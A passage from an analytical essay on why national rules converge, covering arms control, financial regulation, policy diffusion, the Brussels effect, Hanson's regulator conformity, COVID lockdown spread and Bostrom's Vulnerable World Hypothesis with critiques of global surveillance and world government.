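Some exemptions are written into the rules. The NPT exempts five countries from its ban on nuclear weapons, and the same five can veto Security Council decisions. Trager concludes that arms control generally does not happen when it would limit the power of strong countries.

Chemical weapons seem to contradict Trager's argument, because Russia and the United States owned more than 90 per cent of the stocks that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared and destroyed. Trager answers that some powerful countries thought they had more effective weapons. The US law that implements the convention also lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that might threaten national security. Russia apparently still had chemical weapons, since Britain concluded that Russian agents used a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, five months after Russia had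 celebrated destroying its declared stocks.

*Global Shell Games* (2014) tested whether rich countries follow their own financial rules. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,000 emails to firms in 182 countries, asking for companies whose owners would stay anonymous. Nearly half of the replies contained no request for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which the FATF and other rich-country clubs had threatened for years, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

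In 2016 the FATF's assessors gave the United States their lowest mark for identifying the owners of companies, but the FATF never put it on its lists of countries with weak controls. Congress passed a law in 2021 to fix the problem, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies from it. The FATF has listed other members, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa. Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to blacklist Russia, but the FATF has only suspended Russia's membership.

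Weaker states have also sought these rules themselves. Ireland, a small neutral country, began the UN campaign for a non-proliferation treaty in 1958. A country that does not want nuclear weapons benefits a good deal if inspectors can show that its neighbours have none. Argentina and Brazil had rival nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, and in 1991 they created a joint agency to inspect each other, before either had joined the NPT. The countries that these unequal rules restrict most can therefore still want them for their own security.

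National laws have converged, but these regimes have centralised little by Butcher's definition, which depends on who controls laws, taxes and armed forces. The Security Council and the FATF come closest to centralising, because they now decide part of what national criminal law must contain. But national police, courts and regulators enforce those laws, and no international body can compel a great power to enforce them.

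Some enforcement power has also moved to a single state, the United States. Most large international banks need access to the American banking system because so much trade is in dollars, so they take American penalties seriously wherever they are based. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay the United States almost $9 billion for handling payments that broke American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Enforcement is more centralised in the sense that fewer authorities carry it out, but it depends on one government's policies and on the use of its currency.

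## Global rules that spread without a security motive

Governments have adopted similar company taxes, school systems and product standards, although none of these protects people from violence or catastrophe. Since rules can become alike without a common danger, a rule that spreads after a disaster may spread in large part for other reasons.

Between 1980 and 2000, the share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30 per cent to almost 60 per cent, while many governments sold state companies and let money cross their borders more freely. In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) compare four reasons why one government's choice might affect another's, each with different implications for who adopts a rule and when. If security were the cause, the most threatened countries should adopt first, and interest in the rule should fade as the danger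 passes.

| Cause | How it works | What would distinguish it from security |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | A government matches its rivals for fear of losing exports or investment | Countries follow their trade rivals, even when neither is in danger |
| Learning | A government sees that a rule has worked elsewhere | Adoption rises after evidence of success and falls after evidence of failure |
| Imitation | A government copies its peers, prestigious countries or expert opinion | Countries adopt rules they do not need or cannot carry out |
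| Coercion | A powerful state, lender or market makes refusal expensive | Adoption depends on how much a country needs that state, loan or market |

A rule can spread for reasons other than its purpose. The FATF's rules against terrorist financing are meant to provide security, but many countries adopted them to keep their banks' foreign business. If fear of terrorism were the main cause, countries with many attacks would have adopted the rules first, even if they depended little on foreign banks.

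### Treaties, taxes and democracy

Bilateral investment treaties give foreign investors legal protection in countries whose courts they may not trust. In one study that Simmons and colleagues introduce, developing countries were much more likely to sign these treaties after their main rivals for trade and investment had done so. Countries that borrowed from the International Monetary Fund also signed more often, which may reflect pressure from the lender. Governments may also have learned from experience, because more countries signed in years when the treaties were most strongly associated with foreign investment. Sharing a region, a language or a colonial past made no difference.

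Another study examined company taxes after the United States cut its main rate from 46 to 34 per cent in 1986. The countries that followed most closely had economies organised like America's, and the study attributes this to competition for investment. But Britain had begun a similar cut two years earlier, so the United States did not start the whole trend.

Governments that cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s responded to evidence that smaller public sectors helped the economy and largely ignored evidence that bigger ones did. Economists had already persuaded them that downsizing was the solution, so their learning was partly imitation. In the conclusion to a later book on the same subject, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons report strong support for competition and imitation as explanations, but doubt that governments have enough information to learn as rationally as economics textbooks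 assume.

Danger slowed the spread of democracy. Democratic movements gained strength from powerful democratic groups in neighbouring countries, but they were less likely to succeed when a neighbouring country was in civil conflict.

These studies do not measure how much security contributed, because a shared fear of attack is not one of the four explanations. But if governments had signed investment treaties mainly for protection from violence, the treaties would be unlikely to spread among trade rivals.

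### States that look alike whatever their needs

In *World Society and the Nation-State*, Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997) give imitation a much larger role. They argue that scientists, professionals and international organisations spread a worldwide culture that defines what a proper state looks like, and that governments follow this model whatever their own circumstances.

"World Society and the Nation-State" (Meyer et al., 1997) considers what would happen if explorers found an unknown society on an island. It argues that the society would soon have a government with the usual ministries, a seat at the United Nations, a census and a plan for economic growth, and that we could predict all this without knowing anything about the islanders' history or wishes.

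Their best evidence is that very different countries changed in the same way at about the same time. Women's university enrolment, for example, grew rapidly everywhere. It should have grown mainly in developed economies if economic need determined it, and in Western but not Islamic countries if religion or tradition did. Smaller families and new kinds of jobs may have contributed, but these reached different countries at different times.

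In the 1950s statisticians at UNESCO, the UN's education agency, needed comparable figures, so they reported enrolment for six years of primary school followed by two stages of three years each. In the following decades many countries organised their schools this way, generally without checking whether it suited them. Agustina Paglayan's account of governments that feared revolt may explain why some countries first built national school systems, but it can hardly explain why so many later chose the same number of years.

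Countries often adopt the model only on paper, which Meyer and colleagues call decoupling. Creating an education ministry is easier than building schools. Simmons and colleagues describe a similar finding about treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified them, but ratification raised welfare spending only in developed countries.

Decoupling makes the theory hard to test, because a country counts as support whether it carries out a policy or only announces it. Meyer and colleagues argue that even religious and nationalist movements that reject the world model mostly strengthen it, since they also want schools, health care and a nation-state. The Taliban have kept Afghanistan's ministries and central bank, as the theory would predict, but they banned women from universities in 2022. If the theory counted the ban as conformity too, it would rule out very little.

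World society also makes states more alike without uniting them. Governments copy the model of an independent country, and Meyer and colleagues report that sovereign countries almost never become dependent again. This convergence may make a world state less likely, because it gives each people a strong claim to a state of its own.

Security may have helped start the process. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the Second World War may have been a key factor in the rise of these models and that the Cold War may have intensified it. They thought agreement on the models might weaken if tensions between the great powers stayed low. One model that still spread requires parties to nominate a minimum share of women for parliament. Argentina introduced the first such law in 1991, as the Cold War was ending, and dozens of countries followed. Some, such as Rwanda, were recovering from wars, but Argentina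 and most of its neighbours were not.

### How European rules reach other countries

A large market can change rules abroad without threatening anyone. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, calls the European Union's power to do this the Brussels effect, and gives five conditions for it:

1. The market is too large for foreign companies to give up.
2. The government has the expertise and staff to make and enforce rules.
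3. It prefers strict rules.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, but capital can go to another country.
5. Companies find it impossible, illegal or too expensive to follow different rules in different places.

The fifth condition often depends on whether making one version of a product costs less than making two. Suppose a company sells 3 million kettles a year in the EU and 7 million elsewhere. A new EU rule adds €1 to the cost of each kettle, while a second production line for the old model would cost €20 million a year. Making every kettle to the EU standard adds €7 million to the cost of those sold outside the EU, so the company does that and saves €13 million a year. People in other countries then buy kettles that meet a rule their own governments did not pass.

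Governments outside the EU may later adopt the rule. A company that already meets the EU standard has a reason to lobby for it at home, because the law would impose the same cost on competitors that do not export.

Two EU laws affected iPhones outside the EU differently. One required new phones to have a USB-C charging socket from the end of 2024, and Apple fitted the socket to its new iPhones everywhere in 2023. The other required Apple to allow rival app stores, and in 2024 Apple did so only in the EU. Switching a software feature on or off by country costs Apple much less than making two kinds of phone. Japan has since required Apple to allow rival stores too, under its own law.

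Bradford argues that the EU's influence abroad is mostly a by-product of its effort to create a single market at home. Some EU rules, such as those on food and chemicals, concern safety, but their spread depends on trade and production costs. If fear of harm were the main cause of that spread, the most dangerous products would have the most uniform rules, even where companies could easily make separate versions.

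Bradford also predicted that the main limits on the EU's power would come from within. In February 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal on patents that the European Parliament had already approved, according to World Commerce Review's *The EU’s digital deregulation push*. That November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone duties under the EU's law on artificial intelligence from August 2026 to December 2027. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the postponement had become law, with some duties delayed until August 2028. The Commission's main reason was that European companies were falling behind, which fits her prediction.

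The United States was also pressing the EU to loosen its rules, which fits less well with Bradford's view that foreign governments could do little to restrain the EU, partly because sanctions would work imperfectly. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* reports that the US commerce secretary told European officials that relief from American steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further changes to digital rules. The Commission had its own reasons to retreat, so we cannot tell how much the tariffs contributed.

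The EU continues to enforce its rules. Fines under its data protection law had reached €6 billion by 2026, according to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam*, although Google still had 87 per cent of the European search market. ECDPM's *Beyond the ‘Brussels effect’* predicts that the EU will rely more on partnerships with other governments. Looser rules in Brussels do not refute the theory, because companies may still prefer a single worldwide standard and may adopt one from elsewhere.

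### Hanson's world elite

Robin Hanson, an American economist, thinks regulators copy one another mainly to avoid blame. In *The World Forager Elite*, a 2020 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he asks why a country that regulates a technology too strictly does not lose it to a more permissive rival. He answers that influential people around the world talk to each other and form a consensus, and regulators who depart from it are blamed far more if something goes wrong. He compares this to a band of foragers who gossip about a problem until they agree, after which anyone who resists loses status.

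This could keep a bad rule in place. Suppose the usual rule fails 10 per cent of the time and a better one fails 5 per cent. A regulator receives one unit of blame for failing with the usual rule, but three for failing with a rule no one else uses. The expected blame is 0.10 units for the usual rule and 0.15 for the better one, so a regulator who wants to avoid blame keeps the usual rule even though it fails twice as often.

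In another post, *Explaining Regulation* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson adds that elites punish private companies for failure without rewarding them for success. This would explain why the shared rules tend to be strict as well as similar.

The evidence for his main examples is uneven:

- **Nuclear power.** Hanson accepts that major powers may have pressed other countries over nuclear power because the technology is close to that of weapons. Nuclear safeguards did spread widely, but policies on nuclear power did not converge. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors, Germany closed its last ones in 2023, and China is building more than any other country.
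- **Aviation.** The similarity of the rules is well documented, but it has a formal source. Governments agreed in 1944 to create an international body that sets aviation standards. The blame mechanism is easier to see in March 2019, after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU a day later, while the American regulator still called it safe. The United States followed on the third day. Hanson's claim that the world copied excessive American rules is a judgement, and a reader replied beneath the post that crashes are what usually lead to stricter rules.
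- **Human cloning.** No country is known to have allowed anyone to clone a baby, and China did not defy the consensus as many people had expected. But the cause is uncertain. Cloned animals often die young or have serious defects, so each government could have reached the same conclusion without consulting the others.
- **Pandemic policy.** Official advice did change quickly. The WHO's 2019 guidance on pandemic influenza did not recommend quarantining people who had been exposed to the virus, yet by spring 2020 most governments were doing so for Covid-19. Hanson says that no strong new evidence explained the change, but governments had seen overwhelmed hospitals in Italy and a steep fall in reported cases in China. He also wrote that authorities everywhere rejected trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Britain began one in 2021.

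Hanson's account fits aviation and the pandemic best, though in both cases people also faced an obvious danger. To support it properly, we would need evidence that regulators followed each other more closely than the danger required.

### Two weeks in March 2020

In the first COVID-19 lockdowns, about 80 per cent of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted the same four measures within two weeks. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examines whether the governments were responding to their own situations or to each other.

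They followed 36 countries from 15 January to 30 March 2020 and recorded when each one closed schools, closed workplaces, cancelled public events, restricted movement or ran a public information campaign. They counted only measures that applied nationwide, of which there were 138. Each country entered the analysis when it reported its first case. The researchers then estimated how various conditions changed the daily rate at which countries adopted a measure, using this formula:

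Rate of adoption = baseline rate × e^(β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …)

Each X is a condition, such as the number of hospital beds per person, and each β gives the strength of its effect. To gauge the influence of other governments, the researchers counted the countries in the same region that had already adopted the measure. Each additional country raised the rate by 32 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 54 per cent). Three earlier adopters would therefore make the rate about 2.3 times as high as with none.

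A country's own death rate was a poor predictor of how soon it acted. Countries with more deaths may have acted more slowly, but that estimate is very imprecise. Other signs of need did predict timing. Densely populated countries acted sooner, and countries with more hospital beds acted later. Population density was the strongest predictor of all, though the size of its effect is uncertain.

More democratic countries were slower to adopt but responded more to adoption by their neighbours. On a democracy scale from 0 to 100, each extra point lowered the rate of adoption by about 6 per cent. The published coefficients imply that one more adopter in the region raised the rate by about half in a country scoring 90 but hardly at all in one scoring 60. The average score was 83, so the near-zero effect applies to only a few countries, such as Turkey.

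Sebhatu and colleagues conclude that governments followed each other's lead, and that some may therefore have locked down too early or too late. Copying is hard to prove, mainly because a virus also spreads between neighbours. If France closed its schools just after Italy, it may have copied Italy or it may have expected Italy's epidemic to arrive within days. Death counts can't distinguish these explanations, because deaths come weeks after infection and a sensible government would act before they rose. The result held when the researchers allowed for the WHO's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March. It also held when they used confirmed cases instead of deaths, but in early 2020 most countries tested too few people to know how many were infected.

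A better test would have compared countries that share a language or close political ties but not a border. If Australia responded more to Britain than to nearer countries with similar outbreaks, the spread of infection could not explain it. Even then, it would be hard to separate imitation from learning, since a government might follow another because it thought the other was better informed.

Threat and imitation both seem to have been necessary for the school closures. No government would have closed a whole country's schools without the virus, but differences in national danger do not fully explain why such different countries acted in the same fortnight. Fear led governments to act, and other governments' decisions helped determine what they did and when.

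### Does danger or safety make regulators conform?

Hanson thinks conformity among regulators is fairly new and has grown as people have come to feel rich and safe, with a large increase in the decades after the Second World War. Michele Gelfand's research on tight cultures instead links conformity to threat. The two claims would conflict if they described the same behaviour.

Gelfand and Hanson may be describing different behaviour. Gelfand studies how strictly people in one country treat each other, while Hanson is interested in how officials in different countries treat a government that acts differently from the rest. Ordinary life in a country could become more relaxed while its regulators paid more attention to foreign opinion.

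The two accounts could also be compatible if safety increases the demand for security. People generally pay more to avoid a given risk of death as they become richer, so a safe and wealthy society may insist on protection from dangers that a poorer one would accept. Hanson himself says in Overcoming Bias' *Staying Like Foragers* that forager elites focused on group members who might gain and use dangerous powers, and that people who think like them now do the same. On this reading, wealth and safety would explain why conformity grew over decades, and fear of particular dangers would explain which subjects officials agree about.

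Researchers could test the accounts by measuring how much national rules differ on many subjects, year by year. If Hanson is right, the differences should shrink during long periods of peace and grow when major countries fear war. If the threat theory is right, the opposite should happen. Cheaper travel and communication would also make rules more alike over time, so it would help to compare countries at the same date. Estonia and Portugal, for example, have fairly similar incomes and both belong to the EU and NATO, but Estonia borders Russia. If Estonia's regulators were quicker than Portugal's to adopt a new international consensus on subjects that EU law leaves open, that would support the threat theory. Researchers would need to compare many such pairs.

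During the pandemic, norms about hand-washing tightened but most others did not. If fear affects officials similarly, they should converge mainly on rules about the danger they fear. Hanson expects them to converge on rules about harmless subjects too. He mentions the allocation of radio frequencies, where he says nearly every country copied an American mistake of the 1920s. That example is doubtful, because Britain had required licences for radio transmitters since 1904.

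The withdrawals from the landmine treaty show how hard the results could be to interpret. Five countries that felt threatened abandoned a rule that most of the world still accepts, as Hanson would expect. But they gave notice within months of each other and for much the same reasons, so they also became more alike. Researchers would have to decide in advance whether to measure agreement with the whole world or only with countries that face the same danger.

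## Whether dangerous technologies would require global control

Existing weapons treaties leave most of the enforcement to individual states, and civilisation has survived so far. That arrangement might fail if someone invented a weapon of mass destruction that was easy to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

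The vulnerable world hypothesis says that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

1. **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
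2. **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
3. **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

This is broader than anarchy in the international sense, because it includes disorder inside countries. Even a well-run state cannot prevent every murder.

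"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today. As a share of population, it is more than twice the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when a danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or world government.

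He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Its definition already contains part of the conclusion, since a technology counts only if surviving it would require changing at least one of the three features. The real disagreements are about whether such a technology exists and how much would have to change to make it safe.

### Four types of vulnerability

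Bostrom's **Type 1** is a technology that lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. In his hypothetical example, "easy nukes", the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, finds that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would make the same discovery, and no government could collect all the glass. One person could not devastate civilisation this way, but hundreds of people might each destroy a city.

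The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive it needs to be to count as Type 1. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend the year making a germ that kills billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

**Type 2a** gives powerful actors a strong reason to cause mass destruction, as in the "safe first strike" scenario. During the Cold War, each superpower had missile submarines that the other could not reliably find, so the victim of a surprise attack could retaliate. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever fired first might have escaped almost unharmed. Each side would then have had a reason to fire first.

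In **Type 2b**, a great many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming" in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. Drivers and factory owners would still find it convenient to burn fuel.

**Type 0** is an accident that nobody had good reason to expect. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment starts a reaction that turns the Earth into exotic matter. Physicists calculate that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

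The types need different remedies:

| Type | Source of the danger | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: easy nukes | A few people who want destruction | Essential | Needed if some states will not police their own people |
| 2a: safe first strike | Powerful states with a reason to attack | Little help, and may make matters worse | Essential |
| 2b: worse global warming | Many people who each do slight harm | Ordinary enforcement is usually enough | Needed to stop states leaving the effort to others |
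| 0: surprising strangelets | Bad luck | Little help | Useful mainly for restraining less careful developers |

For Type 1, the policing would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may belong to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide. If police everywhere stopped 99.9 per cent of them, at least eight would still succeed. The world could survive losing eight cities, but not the release of eight germs that could each kill billions.

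Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers watch the recordings it selects. At his illustrative price of $140 per person a year, this would cost roughly 1 per cent of world output. A fatal epidemic could start in a single country that refused to take part, so some Type 1 dangers would also require a global authority.

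Domestic surveillance does not solve Type 2a, where the state is the danger. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. In his argument, the global authority could be a single superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency, and need not be a democratic world state.

### Needed, desirable or likely?

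People who discuss the hypothesis often conflate three claims: that global control would be necessary, that it would be desirable, and that it will happen.

Bostrom thinks that if we may invent several types of civilisation-destroying technology, only much stronger policing and much stronger global governance would give civilisation a general ability to survive them. He argues that the alternative of stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives might help where the danger comes mainly from a few governments (Type 2a). But where individuals or small groups could cause mass destruction (Type 1), it could require changing almost everyone who would do so even at great harm to themselves.

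Some dangers may need much less than global control. For example, closely supervised companies could make DNA to order, so that their customers would not need to own DNA synthesis machines. Governments could also screen the staff of certain laboratories. These measures centralise control over one technology without extending it to the rest of life, but each protects against only some of the technologies that could devastate civilisation.

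Bostrom offers one reason to favour global control, which grows stronger as the hypothesis becomes more probable, but he does not say whether global control would be desirable overall. Someone who thought the hypothesis had a 10 per cent chance of being true, and global control a 30 per cent chance of ending in permanent tyranny, could accept his whole argument and still oppose global control.

The third claim does not follow from the other two. People create an institution to meet a need only if they recognise the need in time, agree on what to do and are able to do it. In the Cold War, both superpowers knew that nuclear war could destroy them. Getting rid of most of their weapons would have reduced the danger and, according to Bostrom, might have saved more than $10 trillion. The world's arsenals nevertheless grew to about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and decades of negotiation led to only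 limited disarmament.

A greater danger might create more will to act, but it could also make agreement harder. Fear of disarming first helped defeat the Baruch Plan, and that fear would be even stronger in the "safe first strike" case.

Timing is another difficulty. A treaty can take decades to negotiate, whereas a blogger might need only a week to explain how to turn a published experiment into a weapon. Protection would then have to be in place before anyone could point to the danger, when people are least willing to pay for it. Bostrom suggests that governments could build a surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later ruler would only have to switch the system on.

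He also sees a much clearer trend towards surveillance within states than towards effective governance above them. Surveillance, one of his two remedies, may therefore arrive without the other. That would give some protection against individuals, but it could make conflicts between states worse.

### Why the number of capable actors matters

A simple calculation shows why Type 1 dangers depend so much on how widely a technology spreads. Suppose n actors could each cause a catastrophe, and each independently has a probability p of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is:

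1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million, the results are:

| Capable actors (n) | Risk in one year | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | Over 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Practically certain |

Nobody in the table is more malicious than anyone else. The danger rises only because more people have the means.

Defences lower p. If they stop 90 per cent of attempts, the yearly risk with 100,000 actors falls from 9.5 per cent to about 1 per cent. Keeping the technology from 90 per cent of those actors has the same effect. But a yearly risk of 1 per cent adds up to 63 per cent over a century, so either measure would have to keep improving.

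The formula also assumes that actors behave independently. Suppose the 100,000 actors belong to 100 groups of 1,000, and each group attacks together or not at all. If each group has a one in a million chance of attacking in a given year, the yearly risk of any attack is only 0.01 per cent, but an attack would involve a thousand actors at once. Acting in groups therefore lowers the risk of devastation from the germ, since a single attack is enough. It raises the risk from easy nukes, where devastation takes hundreds of attacks, because 100,000 independent actors would almost never attack that often in one year. Imitation could be worse still, since the first attack may give other people the idea.

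Well-meaning people can also add to the danger. Suppose 1,000 scientists know a dangerous secret, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of deciding that publishing it would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one publishes is over 99 per cent. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the government. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, believed that secrecy mainly protected the people who made the weapons.

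### Is destruction getting easier?

Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post about an early version of Bostrom's paper, he says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or computer hacking. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 2,000 years ago.

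Hanson also quotes Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's who plotted an index of how lethal weapons are in theory. The index rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47, and heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. A reader of the post objected that someone who steals a weapon does not have to pay what it cost to build.

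Kelly's claim is hard to check, but it is more plausible than it sounds. In 2015 an airline pilot killed 149 other people by deliberately flying into a mountain. Arson is an ancient method, and in 2003 a man with a container of petrol killed 192 people by starting a fire on a South Korean underground train.

A flat trend weakens the case for acting now, but it would not refute Bostrom's hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns a discovery that nobody has made yet, and a single discovery could break the trend. A steady rise in the harm done by small groups would be some of the best advance evidence for a Type 1 vulnerability, and without it the probability of one is largely a matter of judgement. Hanson wrote before the recent advances in artificial intelligence, so his observation is not a reliable guide to the present.

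Hanson also worries that unlikely but extreme scenarios make bad policy, just as lawyers warn that "bad cases make bad law". Someone can always answer an extreme scenario that supports more government with one that supports less. Bostrom says little about the drawbacks of global control because he considers them well known. Hanson replies that anyone who looks for new benefits of governance should also look for new drawbacks. He would prioritise making governance more competent, and does not conclude that it should stay weak.

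### Who would want to destroy civilisation?

In the calculation above, p is a fixed number. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that p depends on how people live and how governments treat them. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

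Ćirković proposes that totalitarian governments and ideologies radicalise a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. If so, strict surveillance could increase the danger it is meant to prevent. If a surveillance system stopped 90 per cent of attacks but made ten times as many people want to attack, just as many attacks would succeed as before, and everyone would have lost their privacy.

A novel can illustrate this mechanism but is not evidence for it, and the historical record is mixed. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, developed in a democracy. But many historians think that torture in Egyptian prisons helped to radicalise Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda.

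Bostrom thinks that, even if Ćirković is right, halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be. If it let one person kill everybody, a single remaining attacker would be enough. Halving would prevent devastation only if the number of attackers needed lay between the old total and the new one. Ćirković replies that even a partial reduction would buy time.

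He also suggests that researchers could map how possible technologies depend on one another, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and steer away from the dangerous ones. Such a map would help governments and funders set priorities. But a map detailed enough to identify dangerous technologies would also help anyone who wanted to develop them, so somebody would have to control access to it.

Ćirković presents both ideas as additions to Bostrom's proposals. Neither needs a world authority, and he thinks work on them could begin now.

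### Faster progress or safer progress?

Some defenders of Enlightenment values, meaning political liberty and free scientific progress, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the urn. They argue that new technologies also provide remedies. For example, better vaccines and protective equipment could make an engineered germ much less dangerous, and a richer society can afford more protection. If every black ball has a remedy somewhere in the urn, a society that draws many balls at once is more likely to draw a black ball and its remedy together.

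The effect is real but can be small. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its remedy. The black ball comes out before the remedy half the time if people draw one ball at a time, and about 45 per cent of the time if they draw ten at a time.

Developing remedies faster could matter more. If a vulnerability carries a 9.5 per cent risk of catastrophe each year until a remedy arrives, waiting ten years means a 63 per cent risk, while waiting five means 39 per cent. But faster research would also bring the next black ball sooner. After a remedy is invented, factories still have to produce it and people have to accept it. The argument also assumes that every danger has a workable remedy, which may be false, since nobody has an affordable way to protect a city from a nuclear explosion.

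Bostrom's alternative is differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This could help even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because the order in which inventions arrive still matters. He would encourage disease monitoring and air filtration, and advises against work on laser uranium enrichment, which could make nuclear weapons easier to produce.

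This approach does not need a central authority, because scientists can choose what to work on, and charities and governments can choose what to fund. But it requires some way to tell in advance which inventions are dangerous, which is hard because many have both helpful and harmful uses. For example, research on making vaccines more cheaply might also make germs easier to produce.

A further problem with slowing a technology by law is that the most dangerous users are often the least obedient. A ban on laser enrichment would probably stop companies that make reactor fuel sooner than it would stop a government that wanted a bomb. Funding protective work avoids this problem, and mistakes matter less, since an unnecessary air filter does little harm. It is probably the best first response to an uncertain danger, but Bostrom is right that it cannot solve everything. If destruction remains easier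 than defence however far technology advances, giving defence a head start only postpones the danger.

### The dangers of a single authority

A world government strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would itself be dangerous. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the worst outcome for freedom would be a totalitarian state that covered the whole world. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* quotes his argument that neither the rulers of such a state nor their subjects would have a free society nearby to show them a better way of life. The rulers could also let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind a rival. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help them, because it is easier to prevent all change than to work out which changes threaten their power.

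The legal scholar Ilya Somin makes a similar case in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the example of the West helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe. A global regime would face neither threat. With no nuclear-armed rival, it could also use its weapons on a rebellious city without fear of retaliation.

Somin supposes that a democratic world government has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, and says this adds up to 37 per cent over a century. The correct figure is 63 per cent, since 37 per cent is the chance that it stays democratic. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and he guesses that even if a world government came into existence, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50 per cent.

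A tyranny without rivals may still fall. Qin had no rival Chinese states left when rebellions from within destroyed it. But its emperors could not watch every subject all day. Bostrom's panopticon would make rebellion much harder to organise, so surveillance that protected the world from terrorists would also help keep a tyrant in power.

Somin's second worry is that nobody could leave an oppressive world government. People have always escaped bad governments by moving, and he thinks they choose more carefully when they move than when they vote, because one vote almost never decides an election. He accepts that a world government might open borders and make moving within it easier, but people would still have nowhere outside it to go.

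Surveillance could also increase pressure to conform without any change in the law. Bostrom notes that people who think everything they say is recorded might stop saying anything provocative, and that an intolerant majority could use the system to impose its views. Of the mechanisms in the long-run argument, this one would most directly combine centralisation with stricter norms.

A single government would also lose the variety that Mill valued and make its mistakes everywhere at once. Suppose 20 countries each have a 10 per cent chance of choosing a disastrous economic policy. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them choose it is negligible, and those that avoid it can help the others. A world government that was equally likely to err would have a 10 per cent chance of imposing the policy on everyone.

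Hanson is concerned about this loss of competition. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he lists adaptiveness as one of three tests of a government, along with effectiveness and serving people's preferences. Assadi reports that Hanson has argued elsewhere that law, software and companies tend to "rot" with age. Unlike a failing company, a failing world government would have nothing to replace it. He does not expect good government to remove this danger, and in *Beware Competent World Govt* he suggests that better ways of governing would let organisations grow larger and might even lead to a world government.

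However, separate countries will not necessarily try different approaches. If regulators around the world copy one another as much as Hanson believes, every country could make the same mistake even without a world state.

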